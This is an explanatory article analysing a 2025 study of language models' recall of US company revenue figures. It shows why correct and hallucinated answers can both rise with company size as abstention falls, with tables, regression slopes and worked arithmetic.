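# Why a language model may invent more facts about well-known companies that it also answers correctly

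## How a language model answers a question about a company

Language models give both more correct and more wrong revenue figures for large companies than for small ones. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) found both effects in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* when they asked several models for the yearly revenue of US public companies. The larger number of wrong figures is puzzling, since more training text about a company ought to mean fewer mistakes about it.

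### How facts get into the weights

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and keep adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. If many documents give a company's revenue for a certain year, these adjustments also make the model more likely to output that figure when a user asks for it, even though nobody entered the figure as a separate fact. For a model, knowing a fact can mean no more than being likely to output it when asked.

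Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from stacked layers. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that the feed-forward parts work as a memory in which each "key" responds to a pattern in the text so far and is paired with a "value" that favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. This memory has limited room. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) cites earlier work in which the amount of information a transformer could store grew in proportion to its number of parameters, so a small model has less room for rare facts than a large one.

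*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research into the internal activity of models to describe how a model completes the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The early layers build a representation that encodes attributes of Obama at the position of his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The upper layers then extract the requested attribute, and the model outputs "Honolulu". A model presumably recalls a company's revenue in the same way, with the added difficulty that it has to combine the company's name, the word "revenue" and the year to pick out one number among dozens.

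What a language model learns in training differs from a table of companies and years in important ways. A reader can use a table in either direction, but *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which further training on statements of the form "A is B" did not teach models that B is A. A table can also have blank cells, whereas a pretrained model assigns some probability to every possible next token, so a prompt about revenue tends to produce a plausible-looking figure whether or not the training text contained the right one.

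For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the lead author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The same group's *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) returns to this example and contrasts birthdays with country capitals. Capitals recur throughout the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. But if the text never gives a person's birthday, a model has no pattern to work it out from.

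Revenue is probably between the two. A company's sales in 1997 usually resemble its sales in 1996, so a guess based on neighbouring years may be close, or it may be off by 15%.

### Answering from memory and looking things up

Many AI systems can also search the web or read a document that the user supplies. The answer then depends on what the model reads, and the typical mistakes change. The model may open the wrong filing or read the wrong row in the correct filing. When a model answers from memory, it has only its weights and no document to check the figure against.

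*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests the two abilities separately. One of its benchmarks has 2,104 short questions that models must answer without tools. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in training, so a failure usually means that the model could not recall something from its training. Another benchmark has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same search engine. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.5% of the memory questions and 73.2% of the search questions correctly, and GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% and 67.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, scored about 63% on both.

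These scores show that a model's rank on one ability is a poor guide to its rank on the other. The gaps between the scores do not measure how much a search engine adds, because the two sets contain different questions. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately made the memory set hard by keeping only questions that five other models had all failed.

Everything below concerns answers from memory. Shah and colleagues gave the models a one-sentence question and no documents, so any revenue figure had to come from the weights. (Someone who actually needs the figure should look it up.)

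### Three outcomes

When a factual question has a single right answer, a language model can give a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. In the revenue study, a figure counts as correct if it is less than 10% away from the recorded one, and as wrong otherwise. A reply with no figure counts as no answer. Apple's revenue for 2018 was $265.6 billion, so $250 billion would count as correct and $300 billion as wrong.

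A definite answer that is false is usually called a hallucination, and giving no answer is called abstention.

Scores that report only the share of correct answers don't distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a general-audience companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the first three. The answer rate is the share of questions that get a definite answer, right or wrong, and accuracy when answering is the share of those answers that are correct.

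| Model | No answer | Correct | Wrong | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 48% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 99% | 24% |

The older model, o4-mini, gets slightly more questions right and nearly three times as many wrong. It is hard to tell from this which model has the better memory, because they differ mainly in how often they answer.

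What counts as an abstention depends partly on how researchers choose to define it. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count "I don't know", "I am not sure", "I can't say" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions. Shah and colleagues used a simpler test, in which a program searched each reply for a revenue figure. A reply such as "I am not certain, but perhaps $40 million" could therefore count as an abstention under the first rule but would count as an answer under the second.

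### How a model learns to abstain

A pretrained model continues text. To get it to decline questions reliably, developers have to train it further, in a stage called post-training. They show the model examples of good replies, or reward it for replies that people or other models have judged better.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such procedure. Meta's developers took passages from the pretraining text, had the model write questions about them, and asked it each question several times. They then compared its answers with the original passage. Where the model kept giving informative but wrong answers, they generated a refusal and trained the model to give that instead. Llama 3 models are among those Shah and colleagues tested.

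*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reviews "abstention fine-tuning" methods, which identify the questions a model can answer correctly and train it to answer those and refuse the rest. They treat the line between the two groups as the model's "knowledge boundary". Some researchers train the model on pairs of replies to make an honest admission of ignorance more likely than an invented answer. Others add a token for rejection to the vocabulary and train the model to shift probability towards it when uncertain. After training, the model may still invent answers, or it may decline questions it could have answered.

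Training a model to abstain when it does not know a figure is hard because developers can probe it on only a sample of questions, which will not cover every company in every year. For other questions, the model has to generalise from the refusals in its training, using whatever internal signal best separated the questions to answer from those to refuse. If that signal depends on the company rather than the particular figure, the model will sometimes answer when it should have abstained.

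Recent results suggest that the problem is still open, at least for smaller models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, using a score that rewards correct answers, penalises mistakes and permits abstention. Training the model itself by reinforcement learning (adjusting its weights to earn a higher score) brought no consistent gain. A separate component that learned which answers to let through did better than a filter based on the model's own confidence. On the TriviaQA question set, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among the answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. It also beat the filter on a second question set, NQ-Open, but never answering would have scored higher.

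### Knowing a company and knowing one fact about it

A model could write pages of accurate text about Apple and still have no reliable memory of the company's revenue in 1997. The training text of any large model must contain a vast number of passages about Apple's phones, founders, share price and lawsuits, but far fewer that state its revenue for that year.

Researchers distinguish entity frequency from fact frequency. Entity frequency is how often the training text mentions a company or any other named thing. Fact frequency is how often the text states a particular fact, such as a company's revenue in 1997. A company listed every year from 1980 to 2022 has one entity frequency but 43 fact frequencies for its annual revenue alone, and these may differ widely.

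Entity frequency and fact frequency are hard to count because writers do not always repeat a name. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the mentions of each person, place or organisation in English Wikipedia, then trained small models on it. Their labels connect "the Bills" and "the team" to the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, and distinguish "Buffalo" the team from Buffalo the city. They measure entity frequency as the number of passages that mention the subject of a question, and fact frequency as the number that mention both the subject and the answer.

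The second count is approximate, since a passage can contain a name and an answer without connecting them. It would be even less accurate for revenue, because one document may give a figure in millions while another rounds it to billions, and a matching number may refer to something else.

Shah and colleagues measured a company's size by its market capitalisation, the total value of its shares. They did not count how often a company is mentioned or how often its revenue is stated. Large companies presumably get more of both, but these are two assumptions, and the second does not follow from the first.

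### Odds and log-odds

To measure the effect of size, Shah and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to some other quantity. Here the outcome might be "the model gave a wrong figure". A straight line fitted directly to its probability would sooner or later run above 100% or below zero, so the method works with odds instead. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25, 50% gives odds of 1, and 80% gives odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, which makes it safe to fit with a line:

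$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \log_{10}(\text{market capitalisation}) + \text{a term for the year}$$

The term for the year keeps differences between recent and distant years from being mistaken for differences between large and small companies. The coefficient $\beta$ is how much the log-odds rise with a tenfold increase in market capitalisation. For wrong figures from Llama-3-70B, the larger of the two Llama models in the study, $\beta$ is 0.1914.

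Adding 0.1914 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{0.1914}$, or about 1.21, so a company ten times as large has about 1.21 times the odds of drawing a wrong figure. The probability rises by a smaller proportion than the odds. If it was 20% for the smaller company, it is about 23% for the larger one, and if it was 50%, it rises to about 55%. A company worth $100 billion is three tenfold steps above one worth $100 million, so its odds are about 1.78 times as high.

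The odds in the equation are the probability that the model gives a wrong figure divided by the probability that it gives either a correct figure or none.

### The candidate explanations

There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Revenue figures for large companies may appear more often in training data, which could make a model more likely to answer without ensuring that it has learned the right figure. A model may also answer because it recognises the company's name, whether or not it has stored the figure. Other information it has learned about the company may lead it to a wrong number, just as, in an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model can name Chicago as Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together. Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about large companies and recent years, and training that rewards guessing over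 admitting ignorance may strengthen the effect. The pattern may also arise because models decline fewer questions about these companies, which leaves room for both correct and wrong answers to increase. Some of the figures marked wrong may be real ones that use a different definition of revenue or come from a different financial year.

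## The 2025 revenue study that found right and wrong answers rising together

Shah and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology mainly wanted to know how far back language models' financial knowledge goes and which companies it covers. They found the joint rise in right and wrong answers as a side result. Investors had begun to rely on chatbots for such facts, and the researchers cite evidence that trading volumes drop when ChatGPT is down.

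### The questions and the models

The group took 197,011 yearly revenue figures from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. They cover 17,621 companies on US stock exchanges from 1980 to 2022, including companies that later went bankrupt or left the market for other reasons. On average, there are about 11 years of figures per company and 4,600 companies per year.

Size here means inflation-adjusted market capitalisation on the last trading day of the financial year in question, so Apple in 1997 counts as a much smaller company than Apple in 2018. But a model was trained on the same text about Apple whichever year a question concerns, and it presumably recognises the name equally well in both cases. Size is therefore only a rough guide to how familiar a company is to a model.

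Every question took the form "What was the revenue of Apple in financial year 2018?", with the company and year changed each time. Shah and colleagues kept the wording plain because inexperienced investors would probably ask in the same way. The models got no examples and no instruction on whether to guess or say they didn't know, so the abstentions in the study reflect their default behavior. Each model answered each question once, with a limit of 100 tokens and the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, set to zero. If a model reached the limit before giving a figure, for example because it began with caveats, the reply would count as no answer.

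A program searched the replies for revenue figures and converted them to millions of dollars. To check it, the researchers read 100 replies that a GPT model gave about the year 2010. The program correctly handled both the 85 that contained a figure and the 15 that did not. They report no similar check for the Llama models.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B answered the full set of questions. GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro cost more to run, so the group gave them a sample of 8,600 questions, covering 200 companies for each of the 43 years. Each year's sample had 50 companies from each of four size brackets: below $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, $1 billion to $10 billion, and $10 billion or more. In later slides, Shah and colleagues give the sample as 8,200 questions over 41 years. Because each bracket supplies the same number of companies, very large companies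 make up much more of this sample than of the full set, and comparisons of slopes between the two should allow for that. The group also tried FinMA-7B, a small finance model, but dropped it because it nearly always returned either no text or a number without a unit.

The study was accepted at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, according to a list of papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. All seven models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The slopes below may not hold for current models, especially if those models decline to answer at different rates.

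### How both kinds of answer change with size

For each model, Shah and colleagues fitted one regression for correct answers and another for wrong ones. Each slope in the table is the increase in log-odds when market capitalisation rises tenfold. The odds multipliers are calculated from the slopes.

| Model | Questions | Slope, correct | Odds multiplier, correct | Slope, wrong | Odds multiplier, wrong |
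|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 197,011 | 1.0546 | 2.87 | 0.6053 | 1.83 |
| Llama-3-70B | 197,011 | 1.0091 | 2.74 | 0.1914 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 197,011 | 1.2879 | 3.63 | 0.5222 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4o | 197,011 | 0.9209 | 2.51 | 0.0964 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,600 | 1.5170 | 4.56 | 0.4469 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8,600 | 0.6646 | 1.94 | 0.1159 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8,600 | 0.6688 | 1.95 | 0.0915 | 1.10 |

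All fourteen slopes are positive, and the smallest is GPT-4.5's slope for wrong answers. Right and wrong answers rise together in models from four companies, three American and one Chinese, and in both open and closed models.

Correct answers rise faster with company size than wrong ones in every row. If Llama-3-70B has a 20% chance of giving the right figure for a company, its chance for a company ten times as large is about 41%, while a 20% chance of giving a wrong figure rises only to about 23%. The study therefore shows that a question about a large company is more likely to produce a wrong figure, but it gives no reason to think that, when the model does give a figure, it is less reliable for a large company than for a small one.

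The rise in wrong answers varies a lot between models. From a company worth $100 million to one worth $100 billion, the odds of a wrong figure grow about sixfold for Llama-3-8B and nearly fivefold for GPT-4o-mini, but only by about a third for GPT-4o. Within both the Llama and the GPT-4o families, the smaller model has a much steeper slope. Larger models do not always have flatter slopes, though, since DeepSeek-V3 is very large and its slope is more than twice that of Llama-3-70B.

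Shah and colleagues report that every slope in the table is statistically significant at the 1% level, meaning that if size made no difference, chance would produce a slope this far from zero less than 1% of the time. This calculation normally treats the questions as independent, but here they are not quite independent, because a typical company appears about 11 times and a model that invents one year's revenue will probably invent the next year's too. The group mentions no correction for this. A correction would make all the slopes less certain, which matters most for small ones such as GPT-4.5's 0.0915. The larger slopes would probably still be significant.

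The group also plotted the number of years the model got right for each company against the number it got wrong, once for Llama-3-70B and once for GPT-4o. Companies with high market capitalisations tended to have many of both. This is weaker evidence than the regressions because the plots show counts. A company with five years in the data can have at most five answers in total, right or wrong, while one with 43 years can have 20 of each. Large companies have probably been listed for longer on average, and that alone would raise both counts. The regressions avoid this problem because they use the probability for each question.

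The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each company size would be most useful for explaining the pattern, but the paper gives slopes instead. Shah and colleagues promised to release their code, prompts and model outputs on publication, and anyone with the outputs could calculate the three shares.

### How both change over time

Llama-3-70B gave the correct 2017 revenue for 54.17% of companies, but the correct 1995 revenue for only 6.32%. All four models that answered the full set did better on recent years than on earlier ones. Shah and colleagues call this a "retrograde" bias, because most earlier work on the limits of what models know had looked at events after the models' training data ended.

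News articles and reference sites presumably repeat a company's 2017 revenue far more often than its 1995 revenue, which may help explain the low score for 1995. Missing documents alone don't explain it, because US public companies' annual filings have been freely available since that year through EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's online database. But a filing can be online and still appear only once in a training set, or not at all.

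In all the models, accuracy then dips again for 2021 and 2022 compared with 2018 to 2020. The paper doesn't explain the dip, but in their slides Shah and colleagues relate it to research suggesting that a model's knowledge effectively ends earlier than the cutoff date its developer reports. This seems plausible, since people keep writing about a year for a long time after it ends, and a model trained soon afterwards misses most of that text.

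The models hallucinated at higher rates for the years about which they also gave more correct answers, and Llama-3-70B's rate was much higher than the other three models' for recent years. The researchers calculated these rates only among questions the models failed to answer correctly, whereas their equation for company size counts all questions, so the rise over time and the rise with size measure different things.

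In a plot of GPT-4o's errors, Shah and colleagues found many more wildly wrong figures in the years for which the model gave a figure for a larger share of companies. The higher answer rate may therefore help explain the errors, at least in that model. GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as GPT-4o but hallucinated less for very recent years, so correct answers and hallucinations do not always rise and fall together from one model to the next.

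### Checks that covered only correct answers

Shah and colleagues ran several further tests. In most of them, they confirmed that models give more correct answers about larger or better-known subjects but did not report whether wrong answers also increase.

The group first replaced market capitalisation with other measures of how much attention a company gets:

- **Retail investors:** the number of users of Robinhood, a share-trading app, who held the company's shares between 2018 and 2020. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between 1.11 for Llama-3-70B and 1.77 for GPT-4o-mini.
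- **Access to filings:** how often people opened the company's filings on the regulator's website between 2003 and 2017. The multipliers lie between 1.06 and 1.11.
- **Institutional investors:** how much users of Bloomberg's financial terminals searched for and read about the company between 2010 and 2020. The multipliers are only 1.01 to 1.02, and the result for Llama-3-8B is not statistically significant.
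- **Readability:** a score for how hard the company's annual reports are to read, from 1994 to 2020. Harder reports went with slightly fewer correct answers.

The weak result for institutional investors is unsurprising, because Bloomberg's score compares attention to a company with its level over the previous 30 days. It therefore picks out companies with sudden news rather than companies that are always famous. The Robinhood result is more interesting, since the number of shareholders is closer to a measure of popularity than of size. But the group ran a separate regression for each measure, without including market capitalisation. Popular companies tend to be large, so these regressions don't show whether popularity matters once size is taken into account.

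They also tried error limits of 5% and 20% instead of 10%. For GPT-4o, the slope for correct answers was 0.9558 at 5%, 0.9209 at 10% and 0.9312 at 20%, so the choice of limit hardly affects it. They don't give corresponding slopes for wrong answers, where near misses could make a bigger difference.

Companies join and leave the stock market every year, so comparing 1985 with 2015 also means comparing different sets of companies. To control for this, Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 430 companies with data for every year from 1980 to 2022, using 18,490 questions. The models again did better on recent years, and the slopes for correct answers were 0.8408 for Llama-3-8B, 0.7786 for Llama-3-70B, 0.9567 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.7051 for GPT-4o.

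These slopes are between a fifth and a quarter smaller than those for all companies. One likely reason is that a small company that has stayed on the market for 43 years is better known than a typical small company. The full data include many small companies that existed only briefly, and models may abstain on those especially often. If so, short-lived companies could also account for part of the rise in wrong answers. Calculating the slope for wrong answers among the 430 companies would show how much. For GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, that slope would not have to be much lower than the one for all companies to reach zero.

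To see whether the pattern extends beyond finance, the group asked Llama-3-70B how many points Spanish football teams had finished a season with. The questions covered 1,676 team seasons from 1980 to 2020, across 167 teams in the top two divisions, and the group counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true total. The model did better on recent seasons and on more successful teams. The odds of a correct answer fell by about 42% for every ten places lower a team finished, and were about 23 times as high for first-division teams as for second-division teams.

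The football result suggests that the advantage of well-known subjects is fairly general, but again the group reports only correct answers. Points are also easier to guess than revenue. For a team that finished with 60 points, any answer from 57 to 63 counts as correct, and most teams finish within a fairly narrow range, whereas company revenues run from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars.

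### A test in which the model could decline

In one side experiment, Shah and colleagues gave GPT-4o an explicit way to abstain. For each of 2,751 companies, they asked it to list recent revenues and forecast the next year's. They then asked it to recommend buying or selling the company's shares, or to answer "do not have enough knowledge". GPT-4o chose the last option less often for larger companies.

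The size of this effect depends on how one reads the regression. The group describes it as the same kind they used before, but the constants for the three possible replies add up to about 1 and the slopes to about 0, as they would if straight lines had been fitted to the probabilities themselves. On that reading, GPT-4o declined to give a recommendation for about 89% of companies worth $1 billion and about 83% of those worth $10 billion. More frequent advice to buy accounts for nearly all of the difference.

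This fits the idea that models abstain less on large companies even when the question makes abstaining easy. But the evidence is indirect, because recommending a share requires a judgement about the future, while the main study asked for a recorded fact.

### The explanation from higher confidence

Shah and colleagues write that the joint rise "might be due to the model having higher confidence" about recent years and companies with higher market capitalisations, but they did not measure confidence.

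The group could have measured the model's confidence in several ways. They could have asked it to state how sure it was, or asked the same question many times with some randomness and checked how often the answers agreed. Llama-3-8B is an open model and they ran it on their own hardware, so they could also have recorded the probability it assigned to each token of the figure. They recorded only the text of the replies.

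They also list "a notable trend of overconfidence" among their findings, but their evidence for this is insufficient. Overconfidence means that confidence exceeds accuracy. Suppose a model is 50% confident in each figure it gives for large companies, and half of those figures are right. It will give many wrong figures, yet its confidence will match its accuracy. To show overconfidence, they would have needed to know the model's confidence in each answer as well as the share of answers that were correct.

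The milder claim, that models are more confident about large companies, may well be true. If a model answers whenever its confidence passes some threshold, higher confidence would make it answer more questions, and some of the extra answers would be wrong. But this doesn't explain the confidence, which could come from a trace of the right figure in the weights, from the familiar name, or from other numbers the model has learned about the company. Until someone separates these sources, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that models answer questions about large companies more readily.

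In their later slides, Shah and colleagues describe their result as consistent with OpenAI's argument that modern training rewards models for answering even when they are uncertain, which raises both correct answers and hallucinations. They add no new experiment. Rewards for guessing could explain why models answer so many questions they should decline to answer. But those rewards would also encourage guesses about small companies, so they cannot by themselves explain why wrong answers become more common as companies get larger.

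## How right and wrong answers can both become more common

The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so correct and wrong answers can both become more common as company size increases only if the share of abstentions falls by their combined increase. A model can therefore know more about large companies and still give more wrong figures for them. This arithmetic doesn't explain why the model abstains less.

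### Answer rate and accuracy when answering

Let $a$ be the answer rate and $c$ the accuracy when answering. Then

$$\text{correct} = ac, \qquad \text{wrong} = a(1-c), \qquad \text{no answer} = 1-a.$$

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) calls these two quantities coverage and precision, and treats each decision to answer as the model's prediction that it knows the fact.

Suppose a model gives a figure for 20% of questions about small companies, and a quarter of those figures are right. For large companies, it gives a figure 60% of the time, and half are right. Correct answers rise from 5% of questions about small companies to 30% of questions about large ones, and wrong answers rise from 15% to 30%. Wrong answers double even though each figure is twice as likely to be right, because the model gives a figure three times as often.

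To find when this happens in general, write $a'$ and $c'$ for the rates at which $a$ and $c$ change as companies get larger. The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

$$a'(1-c) - ac'.$$

The first term is the wrong answers that the model adds by answering more questions, and the second is the wrong answers that it avoids by being more accurate. Wrong answers become more common when the first is bigger, which is the case when

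$$\frac{a'}{a} > \frac{c'}{1-c}.$$

The left side is the proportional growth in the number of answers, and the right side is the proportional decline in the share of answers that are wrong. In the example, the number of answers triples while the share that are wrong falls by only a third. No such condition applies to correct answers, because $ac$ always rises when $a$ and $c$ both rise.

### Why wrong answers can rise and then fall

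The answer rate cannot go above 100%, so its growth must eventually level off. If $a$ and $c$ both follow logistic curves with equally steep slopes, the condition simplifies to $1-a > c$, which means wrong answers become more common as long as the abstention rate is higher than the accuracy when answering. For an obscure company, a model abstains often and is rarely right, so wrong answers can still become much more common. For a famous company, it hardly ever abstains, so any further gain in accuracy has to come from replacing wrong answers with right ones.

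The table shows this with invented numbers. Its last column gives wrong answers as a share of failures, meaning all the questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Company | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Little known | 40% | 20% | 8% | 32% | 35% |
| Fairly well known | 70% | 40% | 28% | 42% | 58% |
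| Well known | 90% | 70% | 63% | 27% | 73% |
| Famous | 99% | 90% | 89% | 10% | 91% |

A regression with a single slope for company size can't show a rise followed by a fall. The slope would be some average of the two, depending on how many small and large companies are in the data. The small positive slopes for wrong answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 might therefore reflect a gentle rise across all company sizes, or a steep rise among small companies mostly cancelled by a fall among large ones. Splitting the questions into size brackets would show which is happening.

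When every answer is counted as either right or wrong, the share of wrong answers must fall as the share of correct ones rises. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects of their questions into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views and classified every answer from Llama-3-8B as right or wrong, with no category for abstentions. Correct answers rose from 5% in the least popular group to 52% in the most popular, so wrong ones fell from 95% to 48%. The questions were not about revenue, but the result shows that being well known does not by itself make wrong answers more common.

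The opposite case is a model that answers nearly everything while knowing little. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) derives a minimum for its wrong answers. If a question has $m$ equally likely candidate answers, the share of correct answers can be at most

$$\frac{I + \log 2}{\log m},$$

where $I$ measures how much information the model's learned probabilities carry about which candidate is right. With 1,000 candidates and one bit of information, which is enough to rule out half of them, the limit is about 20%. A model that answers 90% of such questions must get at least 70% of them wrong. Giving the model more time to reason doesn't raise the limit, because on the paper's assumptions reasoning adds no information about the fact.

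The formula gives no usable number for the revenue study, because revenue figures are not equally likely and the 10% margin lets one guess cover many of them. But it does show that if a model starts to answer more questions about a group of companies before it has learned much more about their revenues, most of the extra answers will be wrong.

### Wrong answers per question, per answer and per failure

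Researchers use the term "hallucination rate" for at least three different fractions:

- **Per question:** wrong answers divided by all questions, or $a(1-c)$. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the term in this sense.
- **Per answer:** wrong answers divided by all definite answers, or $1-c$. The same paper reports this separately as the error rate among answered questions.
- **Per failure:** wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not answer correctly, or $a(1-c)/(1-ac)$. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, defines its hallucination rate this way, and also counts partly correct answers among the failures.

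Someone deciding whether to trust a revenue figure from a chatbot needs the rate per answer. The rate per failure shows how often a model invents something when it doesn't have the right answer. In the hypothetical table, the rate per answer falls steadily from 90% to 10%, while the rate per failure rises steadily from 9% to 91%. The number of wrong answers per question rises and then falls.

The rate per failure can rise even while wrong answers become much rarer. Suppose the answer rate goes from 90% to 99% and accuracy when answering from 10% to 80%. Wrong answers fall from 81% of questions to about 20%. But failures fall as well, from 91% of questions to about 21%, and hardly any of the remaining failures are abstentions, so the rate per failure rises from 89% to 95%. The condition for such a rise is

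$$\frac{a'}{a(1-a)} > \frac{c'}{1-c},$$

which is easier to meet than the condition for wrong answers per question. When a model already answers 90% of questions, the left side is ten times as large.

Real models differ in the same way. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A program classified each reply as an abstention, a match with the subject's Wikipedia description, or a mismatch. A matching reply could still contain wrong details, so "wrong" in the table below means the model described something other than the subject. Several figures are calculated from the published rates.

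| Model | No answer | Matching | Wrong, per question | Wrong, per answer | Wrong, per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 39% | 30% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3% | 39% | 59% | 60% | 96% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 89% | 11% | 11% | 97% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B described the right subject equally often, but Gemma-2-9B looks worse on all three measures because it almost never abstained. Although GPT-4.1 gave half as many wrong replies as GPT-oss-20B, it gave more than three times as many per failure.

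Shah and colleagues' chart of hallucinations by year plots them as a share of failures, so a rising line doesn't show that wrong answers became more common. Llama-3-70B failed to give the right figure for about 94% of companies in 1995 and 46% in 2017. Because failures fell by about half, the share of them that were hallucinations would have had to more than double for wrong answers to become more common among all questions. If that share had risen from 40% to 80%, for example, wrong answers would have stayed at about 37% of questions.

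### What the published coefficients imply

The paper reports a constant and a slope for each regression on company size, which can be used to estimate the shares of correct and wrong answers. These estimates leave out the year effects. According to their slides, Shah and colleagues gave each year its own on-off term. Such a model needs one year as a baseline, and the published constant describes that year, probably 1980, the first in the data, when the models answered correctly least often. The levels below are therefore only illustrative, and correct answers about recent years would be much more common.

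For Llama-3-70B, if the regression on wrong answers covers all questions, the estimates are:

| Market capitalisation | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2% | 21% | 77% | 90% |
| $1 billion | 6% | 24% | 71% | 81% |
| $10 billion | 14% | 27% | 58% | 66% |
| $100 billion | 31% | 31% | 37% | 50% |

The answer rate rises from 23% to 63%, and most of the extra answers are correct. A figure the model gives for a company worth $100 billion has an even chance of being right, compared with about one in ten for a company worth $100 million.

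All of this depends on which questions the regression on wrong answers included. Taken literally, the paper's equation compares wrong answers with all other responses, including correct ones, and the odds multipliers given earlier rely on that reading. But the paper doesn't state this plainly, and its yearly hallucination rate excludes correct answers. If the regression on size also covered only failures, meaning questions the model didn't answer correctly, its coefficients describe the rate of wrong answers per failure. The rate of wrong answers per question is then that rate multiplied by the share of questions that were failures.

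The next table gives both versions for a company worth $100 million and one worth $100 billion.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, if the regression covers all questions | Wrong, if it covers only failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 18% | 13% → 47% | 13% → 38% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2% → 31% | 21% → 31% | 20% → 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1% → 27% | 11% → 38% | 11% → 28% |
| GPT-4o | 3% → 32% | 21% → 26% | 20% → 18% |
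| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3% → 20% | 0.6% → 2.3% | 0.6% → 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% → 35% | 43% → 52% | 40% → 33% |
| GPT-4.5 | 7% → 36% | 63% → 69% | 58% → 44% |

If the regression covers only failures, wrong answers become less common as company size increases for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, barely change for Llama-3-70B, and still become more common for the other three models. The share of answers that are wrong falls with company size for all seven models in both versions of the regression.

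Recent years would look even less puzzling in the failures-only version. Wrong answers per question would start to fall no later than when the share of correct answers passed the ratio of the slope for wrong answers to the slope for correct ones. This ratio is about 10% for GPT-4o and 19% for Llama-3-70B. Llama-3-70B gave the right 2017 figure for 54% of companies, so its wrong answers for that year would become rarer as company size increased over most of the range.

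The GPT-4.5 results slightly favor the failures-only version. If the regression covers all questions, the fitted curves imply that GPT-4.5 gives a correct figure 35.5% of the time and a wrong one 68.9% of the time for a company worth $100 billion, which adds up to 104%. If the regression covers only failures, the total is 80%. This evidence is not conclusive, because two separately fitted curves can add up to more than 100%, and few companies were that large in 1980, even after adjusting for inflation.

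The paper's equation and this sum support opposite conclusions. The regression code should resolve the conflict, and Shah and colleagues say they have put it on GitHub with the prompts and model outputs.

Even if the regression covers all questions, correct and wrong answers cannot keep rising together in years when a model rarely abstains. In the hand-checked sample of GPT replies about 2010, for example, only 15% contained no figure. Once the model no longer abstains on questions about large companies, every further correct answer replaces a wrong one.

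### The plot of correct years against hallucinated years

The study plots correct years against wrong years, with one dot per company, and the dots trend upward. Differences in how long the companies were listed could produce this trend by themselves.

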